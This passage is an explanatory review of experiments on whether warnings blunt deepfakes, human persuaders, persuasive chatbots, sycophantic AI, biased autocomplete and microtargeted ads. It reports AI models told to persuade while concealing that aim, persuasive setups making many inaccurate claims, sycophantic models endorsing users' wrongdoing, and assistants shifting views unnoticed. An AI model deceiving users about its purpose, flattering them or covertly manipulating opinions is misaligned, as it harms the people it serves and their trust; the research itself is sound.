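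The generic warning reduced guilt ratings almost as much, leaving a share of about 0.42, but it did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that it made people more doubtful of videos in general. The results for the real confession support this, since the generic warning removed more than a quarter of that confession's effect, and wrongly calling it a deepfake removed about a third. Guilty people could exploit this doubt by claiming that a genuine recording is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings and say that anyone who labels a video as a deepfake must be sure it is one.

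For the third experiment, the researchers trained a generative AI system on three minutes of an actor telling an unrelated story, then used it to create a video in which a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed to eating meat. The 223 British participants rated whether she had been seen eating a burger. The average rating was 1.04 among people who watched the deepfake after a specific warning and 2.00 among people who watched the real version without one. The experiment had no control group, so it can't be used to calculate the share of the video's influence that remained after the warning. It shows that a warning has a similarly limited effect on a different kind of video and a much less serious offense.

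### Why belief in the warning was not enough

Perhaps the warned viewers were still influenced because they didn't believe the warning. In the first experiment, only 52 of the 75 warned viewers thought the video was a deepfake, and most of those 52 cited something in the video itself, such as visual flaws, rather than the warning.

Even viewers who believed the video was fake were influenced by it. In the first experiment, those 52 people gave Carter the same average guilt rating as the whole warned group, 0.87. In their written explanations, 28 of them (54%) relied on the video to conclude that he was guilty, compared with 12% of the control group. In the second experiment, the 47 people who read either warning and thought the deepfake was fake rated Carter's guilt at 0.43, still significantly above the control group's rating. Half of the 30 people who recognized the influencer video as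 fake after a warning also used it as evidence that Palmer had eaten meat.

These viewers were not a random group, and people who spot fakes may differ from others in many ways. But the comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that only people who rejected the warning kept using the video.

Clark and Lewandowsky raise a more serious problem themselves. John Carter doesn't exist, and participants knew almost nothing about him apart from the video. Some may have treated the scene as the researchers' way of telling them what Carter had done, just as someone watching a crime film knows that a character is guilty even though the film is fiction. For them, using the video would not have been a mistake. None of the written explanations showed this confusion, but Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule it out.

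There is some evidence from outside this kind of fiction. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a research review, describes an experiment in which a deepfake of a political figure damaged people's attitudes toward the politician even when they did not find it credible. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images in social media posts had a modest effect. A label reduced belief in the claim that the image implied by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. In the second, it reduced the image's credibility by 0.34 standard deviations, more than it reduced belief in the claim, as one would expect if people can distrust a source and still absorb its message.

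### Attacking the person in the video

If a warning alone leaves some of a video's influence, making the speaker in the video less credible might remove the rest. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. They ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each, far more than in the earlier studies.

Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident and statements from people connected with it, including a local politician named Christian Whittaker, who complained about the state of the road. Most then watched a deepfake of a podcast in which a woman said she had seen Whittaker driving the car. Some first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". A control group read only about the accident.

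In the first experiment, the woman spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. Participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and thought Whittaker more likely to be guilty after watching it, although earlier research suggested that people would trust a foreign accent less. Spearing and colleagues suspect that British listeners noticed flaws more easily in an artificial British voice. The warning reduced guilt ratings by a similar amount for both accents, but both warned groups still rated Whittaker as guiltier than the control group did.

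In the second experiment, a narrator introduced the woman before the podcast as either a respected local doctor or a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. Participants trusted the doctor more, and her accusation had more effect on their view of Whittaker. The warning reduced the accusation's effect in both cases, but by more when the witness was a doctor. The researchers had hoped for the opposite, though the doctor's accusation also had more influence for the warning to remove. Even when participants received the warning and heard about the fraud convictions, the deepfake had about half as much effect as it had with the doctor and no warning.

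Spearing and colleagues offer an explanation that dates back to the warehouse fire study. The warning removed the only suspect, and participants had no other explanation of who was driving to put in its place. If this is right, a warning should work better when it comes with a true account of events, as Ecker's retraction did by naming the hockey players. But someone who labels a deepfake often knows only that the video is fake.

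Discrediting the speaker is also unfair when she is a real person, because the deepfake shows her making an accusation she never made.

The way the experiments presented deepfake warnings probably made them more effective than they would be on social media. Spearing and colleagues showed the warning by itself for at least five seconds before the video. A label on social media is usually smaller and easier to miss, and a platform can add one only after someone has recognized the fake.

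## Being told that someone, or a chatbot, is trying to persuade you

A viewer who learns that a video is fake knows that it proves nothing, but a speaker who is trying to persuade people may be right. A campaigner for a new hospital, for example, may have good reasons that listeners would be wrong to ignore. The remaining share of influence should ideally be zero for a deepfake, but that isn't obviously the right target for an argument. Experiments on warnings about persuasion mostly measure how much less people change their minds, not how much better they judge the arguments.

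### What people know about persuaders

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model. Persuasion knowledge is what a person has learned, over a lifetime of experience, about persuaders' motives and tactics. A shopper may know that sales staff earn commission, or that "only two left" is a way to hurry customers. Recognizing a tactic changes what it means to her, so a compliment on the coat she is trying on is pleasant until she sees it as part of the sale. She may still buy the coat, since recognizing a tactic only gives her the chance to decide how to respond.

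On this model, a disclosure should change people's reactions only if they hadn't already worked out what it discloses. Viewers know that advertisers want to sell them things, so telling them so during a commercial would add little. A disclosure would add more to a paid recommendation among a celebrity's holiday photos, which is harder to recognize as advertising.

Psychologists have two main explanations of why a warning might make people resist persuasion. According to Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, published in 1966, people who feel that someone is limiting their freedom try to restore it. So a person who hears that a speech is meant to change her opinion may resist before she knows the topic. The other explanation is counterarguing, in which a warned person thinks of objections and of reasons for her own view, and then listens more critically. This takes effort, so a warning should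 have little effect on people who are distracted or don't care about the topic.

### Warnings before a speech

Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) combined experiments that warned people they were about to hear a case against their own views. Some experiments measured opinions before the message and others after it, so Wood and Quinn analyzed the two sets separately. In the table, a positive effect means that warned people were closer to the persuader's position than the comparison group.

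| When researchers measured opinions | Comparison group | Experiments | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the warning, before the message | No warning | 20 | 0.37 (0.28 to 0.46) |
| After the message | Same message, no warning | 17 | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.28) |
| After the message | No message and no warning | 7 | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.37) |

Surprisingly, warned people shifted toward the persuader's position before hearing the argument. Wood and Quinn think these people were protecting their self-image. Someone who expects to be persuaded can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing in advance, since the message then seems not to have changed her mind. Consistent with this explanation, the shift was large when people expected to hear from an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected to hear from a peer (−0.04). It almost disappeared when the experimenters announced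 that they had canceled the message. On topics that affected people personally, the warning instead moved them away from the persuader's position before the message came.

After the message, warned people had changed their minds less than people who heard it without a warning, but they still tended to be closer to the persuader's position than people who had heard nothing. Adding these two differences gives an effect of about 0.59 for an unwarned audience. The second difference is 0.21, so roughly 36% of the persuasion remained after a warning. This figure is crude because the two differences come from different sets of experiments. Five experiments included both comparisons, and their results varied widely. In three of them, the same calculation gives about 30%, 60% and 70%. In one on joining the Peace Corps, warned students were more persuaded than unwarned ones, and in another, from 1971,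 warned people ended up further from the persuader's position than people who had heard nothing (−0.81). When Wood and Quinn allowed for real differences between experiments, the interval for the difference between warned people and those who heard nothing widened to between −0.15 and 0.61, so there may have been no remaining persuasion on average.

Their results favor counterarguing over reactance as the explanation. Warnings that disclosed only the intent to persuade produced about as much resistance (−0.45) as warnings that disclosed only the topic and the speaker's position (−0.42), although reactance theory predicts that intent should matter most. In the experiments that compared more and less personal topics, a warning had a strong effect when the topic affected people's own lives (−0.92) and almost none when it didn't (−0.01). Distracting people between the warning and the message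 also eliminated the warning's effect.

### When the persuader makes the disclosure

In these experiments a researcher gave the warning, but in ordinary life it often comes from the person with something to gain, such as a doctor who declares payments from a drug company. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment on how such a disclosure affects both the person who makes it and the person who receives it.

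Some participants estimated how much money was in jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely before suggesting a value. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate. The rest earned more if it was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In half of these cases, the estimators were told about the conflict of interest.

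Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more than those who weren't told, but by less than the extra $4. They made worse estimates and earned less money than the estimators who weren't told, while their advisers earned more.

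Cain and colleagues suggested that an adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate, and that she may also feel that a listener who has had fair warning can look after himself. The estimators had the same difficulty as Wilson's students had with their ID numbers, because even if they knew the advice was too high, they did not know by how much.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In 2013 Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more obliged to follow it, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when they could decide in private.

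### How persuasive chatbots have become

Chatbots now persuade people enough that a warning could substantially reduce their effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the policy again. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

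The average setup moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. Conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by one. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

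Most of this persuasive power came from information. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's values, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive setups produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average. Around 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

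Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with video advocacy, a real form of campaigning. Chatting with one of four models raised the share of Americans who supported lower college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, compared with people who watched an unrelated video. A 30-to-60-second advocacy video raised it by 13.5 points.

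*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with people who had strong incentives to win. The figures below show how far each kind of persuader moved opinions on British policies, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 |
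| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human reply length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

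Warned people need time to counterargue, and the researchers note that long, rapid messages may leave them less opportunity to evaluate each claim. Participants also could not easily tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people felt their partner had lied (r = 0.05). Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

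### An AI label and a statement of purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the best direct test of disclosure in such conversations. The study ran in the last week of July, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to require chatbot providers to tell people they are talking to an AI.

They recruited 1,500 British adults and gave each one a policy from a list of 60, chosen because people had been fairly strongly persuaded on them in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments. Participants rated the policy on three 100-point scales, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and rated it again. Participants knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot had Hackenburg's most effective instructions, which were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to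 persuade.

One group saw no notice. A second saw a card for at least ten seconds before the chat, which showed the European Commission's badge for AI-generated content and said that their partner was an AI. A banner repeated this throughout the conversation. The third group's card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it was not supposed to admit this during the chat. Participants in this group could also read the instructions themselves and a note that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions. Their banner repeated that the chatbot was there to change their opinion.

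| | No notice | AI label | AI label and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Change toward the chatbot's position (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Recalled the notice afterwards | – | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Openly disagreed during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The label had no measurable effect, and unlike in most of the warning experiments in earlier sections, the results could establish this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to ignore differences smaller than 3.7 points. After adjusting for starting opinions, the label group differed from the group without a notice by 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so an effect of more than about two points in either direction is unlikely. The label also left people's warmth toward the chatbot and their sense of manipulation practically unchanged.

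The likely reason is that participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. When asked, 98% of those who saw no label said they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label. Under Friestad and Wright's model, a notice that tells people what they have already worked out should have no effect. The experiment doesn't cover people who mistake an automated social media account for a human, and they might react differently.

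Disclosing the purpose reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2), and the estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 policies. About a fifth of the people given the disclosure could not correctly recall it. If it affected only those who could, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

Compared with the label group, these participants were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them (by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale), reported more counterarguing (0.49) and felt more manipulated (0.62). They were not clearly angrier, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. The increase in counterarguing fits Wood and Quinn's finding that resistance comes from thinking of objections, but it does not prove it. The researchers asked about counterarguing after the second opinion rating, and people who had not changed their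 minds may have remembered objecting more.

The third group read several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Knowing that the chatbot would hide its aim may have put people off more than the aim itself did.

### A general warning about chatbots

People can also be told that chatbots sometimes persuade, without being told anything about the one they are using. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They warned people in one short paragraph that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

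In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which way the model was instructed to push them. The model argued against each participant's opinion, but for people near the middle of the scale, the researchers picked its side at random.

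Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Adding the direction to the general warning made no significant difference, although only the second experiment tested this. Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by only an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, and the interval excludes a drop of more than about 2.4 points.

The 48% figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Warnings reduced opinion change by an average of 2.1 points, and unwarned participants changed their opinions by an average of 8.4 points, which would make the reduction about a quarter. The two calculations differ partly because opinions moved much more on some topics than on others, and Orchinik and Rand calculate a percentage for each topic and strategy before averaging. Their method is reasonable if a warning removes a constant fraction of persuasion,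 but the resulting "half" is a weighted average of many small, noisy comparisons.

A warning was less successful in a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). Some participants read that the chatbot would promote certain products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products throughout. The researchers concluded that such notices, modeled on the ones online shops already use, appeared insufficient. Even after the researchers explained the whole experiment, most participants kept the book they had chosen. They may have had little reason to change their minds, since it is easier to be content with a book than to defend a political position.

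### Telling people that a chatbot favors the other party

A warning can also work by making people suspect the chatbot's politics. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was told to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

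Before the chat, one group read nothing. A second read that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts, without saying which way. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The fourth read this too, along with facts about the politics of Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Altman had given money to both parties' causes, so the researchers could present him to either side as an opponent without inventing anything.

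Participants who read no message moved 1.20 points toward the economists on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who read the strongest message moved 0.86 points, 28% less (95% interval 16% to 40%). The strongest message also reduced the share who completely abandoned their original belief from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read it wrote more and argued more, which again looks like counterarguing.

The notice about undirected bias had no detectable effect, although a reduction of about a sixth can't be ruled out. Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general, but it worked. This may be because their participants learned that a chatbot can be trying to persuade, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's second group learned only that it can make unintended errors. The two teams also used different topics and scales, so the comparison is only suggestive.

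If the economists are right, the warning made people worse informed. ChatGPT had been instructed to be truthful and was arguing for the expert view, but partisan suspicion led more people to keep believing a misconception. A politician who wants voters to distrust an accurate chatbot could use the same message.

### How much persuasion really remained

Each share in the table is the change in warned people's opinions divided by the change in unwarned people's opinions, which puts the chatbot results on a common scale.

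| Notice | Experiment | Share of the change that remained |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1.04 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 0.50 |
| Chatbots can have instructions to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 0.52 |
| AI systems may be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 0.98 |
| This chatbot's data favor the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 0.77 |
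| The same, with its maker's politics | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 0.72 |

Every participant had a persuasive conversation, so these figures are not quite remaining shares in the sense used so far. The researchers know how much opinions changed between two ratings, but without a comparison group that chatted about something unrelated, such as gardening, they don't know how much opinions would have changed anyway. Hackenburg's teams had such groups.

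If answering the questions a second time would by itself have moved Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants 2 points toward the chatbot's position, the chatbot's real effect would be 10.6 points without a notice and 4.3 with the full one. The share of the effect remaining would then be 0.41. If people would have drifted 2 points the other way, the share would be 8.3 ÷ 14.6, or 0.57. The 6.8-point reduction is sound in either case, because the researchers assigned the notices at random. Chance adds more uncertainty to the share. If the 12.6-point shift without a notice is treated as exact, the interval for the reduction allows a share from about 0.27 to 0.65.

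Drift is a bigger concern in the two American studies. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, partly because some of them held the extreme view only briefly. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots mostly argued against people's starting positions, and DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who held a misconception, so this drift would look like persuasion in every group. The warnings in these two studies may therefore have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the table shows.

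The warnings may also look more effective than they were. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change her opinion may not want to report that it succeeded, and she can easily look independent by giving a second rating close to her first. Wood and Quinn's participants agreed early so as not to seem gullible, which shows that people care about seeming gullible even on a private questionnaire.

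Both main studies measured opinions only once after the conversation, and straight away. A later survey would help to separate what people thought from what they were willing to admit. A notice might also become less effective once people have seen it many times. Psychologists have described a "sleeper effect", in which people remember an argument after forgetting why they distrusted its source. If that happened here, the warned and unwarned groups' opinions could become more similar, although the persuasion would also be fading.

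### What halving the effect is worth

If a notice halves an influence, the half that remains still grows as the influence gets stronger. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot moved people 12.6 points without a notice and 6.3 points when they knew its purpose. If a later system were twice as persuasive, it would move unwarned people 25.2 points. A notice that still halved the effect would leave warned people moving 12.6 points, as far as unwarned people did in 2026. To hold them at 6.3, the notice would have to remove three-quarters of the effect.

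Size alone is unlikely to double persuasiveness soon. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, adding another 12.6 points would take about eight tenfold increases. How a model is trained and instructed matters more. The best combination they found moved people 15.9 points, about 1.7 times as far as the average one. If a notice halved that effect, the remaining 8.0 points would not be much less than the average setup achieved with no notice.

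AI models achieved 12.9 points in the 2026 experiments, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers. If disclosing a chatbot's purpose halved its effect in those conversations too, the effect would be about 6.5 points. The chatbot would then be roughly as persuasive as a skilled human, and it could talk to far more people at once.

### Who writes the notice

The participants who resisted the chatbot best had read an accurate account of its instructions, which the researchers could provide because they had written the instructions themselves. A campaign that tells its chatbot to conceal its aim has little reason to publish that instruction, especially since people who read the full notice considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

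Even an accurate copy of a chatbot's instructions may not show how it influences users. Hackenburg and colleagues made some models more persuasive by having a second model predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change the user's opinion most, and sending that one. A company could use this method with instructions that never mention persuasion. A chatbot that flatters its users may not have been set up to promote any position, in which case there would be no persuasive intent to disclose.

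Persuaders can also adapt to a disclosure, as the advisers with the coin jars did. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment the chatbot could not adapt, because its server had no record of which notice a participant had seen. A company running its own chatbot would know what its users had read, and could train the system on conversations with people who had seen the warning.

A general warning avoids some of these problems because a school, newspaper or public agency can give it without the company's cooperation. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, it worked about as well as telling people which way the chatbot would push them. But it also reaches people who are talking to an honest and accurate chatbot, and Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning would make those people learn less from the chatbot.

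## AI influences that survive a specific warning

Chatbots that argue with people lose about half of their effect when people learn that the aim may be to persuade them (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr; Orchinik and Rand). But AI systems can also influence people without arguing. A chatbot can agree with everything its user says, a writing assistant can finish the user's sentences, and an advertiser can use software to pick the ad that suits someone's personality. Unlike identity labels, the warnings that researchers tested for these three cases described the influence itself, but they still did little to reduce it.

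### A chatbot that takes its user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong. Early research mostly counted how often models accepted false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader kind, in which a model approves of the user's actions or character. For example, if a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model replies that she did what was right for her, it flatters her even though it contradicts her.

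Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than human respondents did. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also approved of 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which are now several generations old, so current models may flatter people more or less than these.

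Three experiments with 2,405 Americans measured how this approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

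| Experiment | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In messages to the other person, 50% of participants who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants also rated the approving replies as better, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. Many described the approving models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

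Each effect in the table is the difference in outcome between approving and disapproving replies. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral reply because people often read neutral replies as approval. Part of each difference may therefore come from criticism that made people doubt themselves, and the experiments can't isolate the effect of approval.

The second experiment resembled a test of an identity label. An AI had written every reply, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from another person. Participants who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it as worse, but the reply's effect on how they judged the dispute was not detectably different. Approval did have a stronger effect on participants who considered its source objective. That gave some reason to hope a notice about sycophancy would help, and Cheng and colleagues suggested trying one.

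### Banners about flattery

Four of these researchers and others then tested the idea in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They asked 2,610 people to talk to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. They instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about one.

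Participants saw either no banner above the chat or one of three banners throughout the conversation. The mildest stated only that the chatbot was an AI, not a human. The next added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The most severe also mentioned evidence that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The table gives each banner's effect in standard deviations, compared with no banner, with 95% intervals in brackets for the two ratings of the conflict.

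| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Perceived objectivity | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | No significant change | No significant change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| AI that may agree when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| The same, with the harm to relationships | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

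Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to return to it. Neither reliably changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

The results do not rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a banner as making no meaningful difference if its interval excluded improvements of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For feeling in the right, neither flattery warning met that standard, because the intervals extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to repair, the warning that mentioned harm met it and the shorter one narrowly missed it.

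Everyone in this experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so there is no comparison group for calculating what share of the chatbot's influence remained after a warning. The live chat in Cheng's study is a rough substitute because it used the same questions and a similar setup. Its published intervals make it possible to convert its effects into standard deviations and compare them with the effects of the shorter warning about flattery.

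| Outcome | Effect of flattery in Cheng's live chat | Change produced by the warning | Approximate share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.3 |
| Willingness to use it again | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.5 |
| Feeling in the right | 0.63 | −0.08 | 0.9 |
| Willingness to repair | −0.26 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

On this estimate, the warning removed about two-thirds of the extra moral trust that flattery had produced, but only about an eighth of the extra conviction. Even if the effect from Cheng's study is exact, the share of the extra conviction that remained could be anywhere from about 70% to slightly over 100%. That range excludes a halving of the effect, which warnings about chatbot persuasion achieved. The evidence on willingness to repair is much weaker. Flattery had reduced this willingness by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so halving the effect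 would be a change of 0.13 standard deviations, which is inside the interval for the shorter warning. The warning that mentioned harm was less effective, and its interval excludes a change that large.

Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. That suggests the result isn't limited to personal conflicts.

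### Suggestions that finish a sentence

Email programs, word processors and social media sites now offer to complete what people are writing. In 2023 Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues reported that such short suggestions could sway opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and published in March 2026, included two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. According to the preprint's abstract, people wrote about important social issues with an AI assistant that offered biased completions, and their attitudes shifted toward the AI's position.

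The issues included whether schools should use standardized tests, whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. When a participant began a sentence about the death penalty, for example, the assistant suggested an ending that leaned one way, without arguing for it. The participant could accept, change or ignore the suggestion.

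Williams-Ceci's team warned some participants beforehand that the AI would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. The team expected this to help because warnings and debriefings had reduced belief in misinformation in earlier research. Neither reduced the shift in attitudes ("nothing helped", Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

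Participants generally didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed, whereas Wilson's students at least had a specific number they could suspect. To correct for an influence after a debriefing, a person has to know roughly what she thought before it. Someone who had never considered whether felons should vote has no earlier opinion to return to, and someone who did have one may misremember it as closer to her present view.

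### Why the words can feel like one's own

Someone reading a newspaper column knows that another person wrote it, so a disclosure about the columnist gives her a reason to discount it. When she uses a writing assistant, the biased idea ends up in a paragraph she wrote about her own opinion, possibly with her own examples.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, describes how this might happen. The interface draws the writer's attention to a suggestion while she is deciding what to say. She thinks about it and, if she uses it, adapts it to her own tone, experiences and reasoning. Suppose a woman is writing about voting rights, and the assistant suggests that people who have served their sentence deserve a say. This reminds her of a cousin who rebuilt his life after prison, so she writes about him. The story is true and she chose to tell it, but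 with a different suggestion she might have remembered a victim of crime instead. When she later asks herself what she thinks about voting rights, she remembers her cousin as her own reason.

The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory suggests another way an AI assistant's influence could survive a warning. Bem argued that people work out their attitudes partly by observing what they have done, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear. On this view, a writer who has just produced a paragraph in favor of voting rights with an AI assistant may take it as evidence that she favors them. A warning that the assistant is biased would help only if she connected the bias to that paragraph.

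*Reactive Writers* doesn't establish cause and effect, and its conclusions apply mainly to assistants that offer opinions. Neither route can fully explain why, as Scientific American reports, attitudes shifted even among participants who used none of the suggested text. They couldn't have mistaken the assistant's words for their own.

Perhaps reading a suggestion is enough to influence a writer. To reject the idea that felons deserve a vote, she first has to consider it, and the reasons that occur to her may still come to mind when someone asks for her opinion. *Reactive Writers* compares this to anchoring, with the suggestions fixing writers' thoughts around one way of seeing the question. If that is right, a person can follow the warning fully by declining every suggestion and still be influenced by them.

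### Advertisements matched to personality

Microtargeting means sending people different messages based on what the sender knows or infers about them. It became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that reportedly used data from more than 50 million Facebook users to target political ads at voters before the Brexit referendum. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a popup warning against one form of it.

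The researchers focused on openness to experience, a personality trait that involves curiosity and interest in new ideas. They used a language model to score the text of 1,552 real political advertisements from Facebook for how much each would appeal to open people, then recruited people who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness. AI did the matching but didn't write the advertisements.

Each participant rated five advertisements that didn't match their personality and ten that did. A popup covered five of the matching ones until the participant closed it. The final version warned that the advertisement appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably psychological microtargeting. Participants in the last two studies also read an explanation of microtargeting and answered a question to check that they had understood the instructions. The researchers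 told them that a browser extension had produced the popup by comparing the advertisement with their answers to a personality test.

| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching advertisements (points on a 5-point scale) | Reduction with the popup | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 0.88 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.78 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 0.63 |

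Participants in all three studies rated matched advertisements as more persuasive than unmatched ones. The popup made the matched advertisements slightly less persuasive each time. This reduction averaged a little under a quarter of the advantage from matching and was statistically significant only in Study 2b (p = 0.046).

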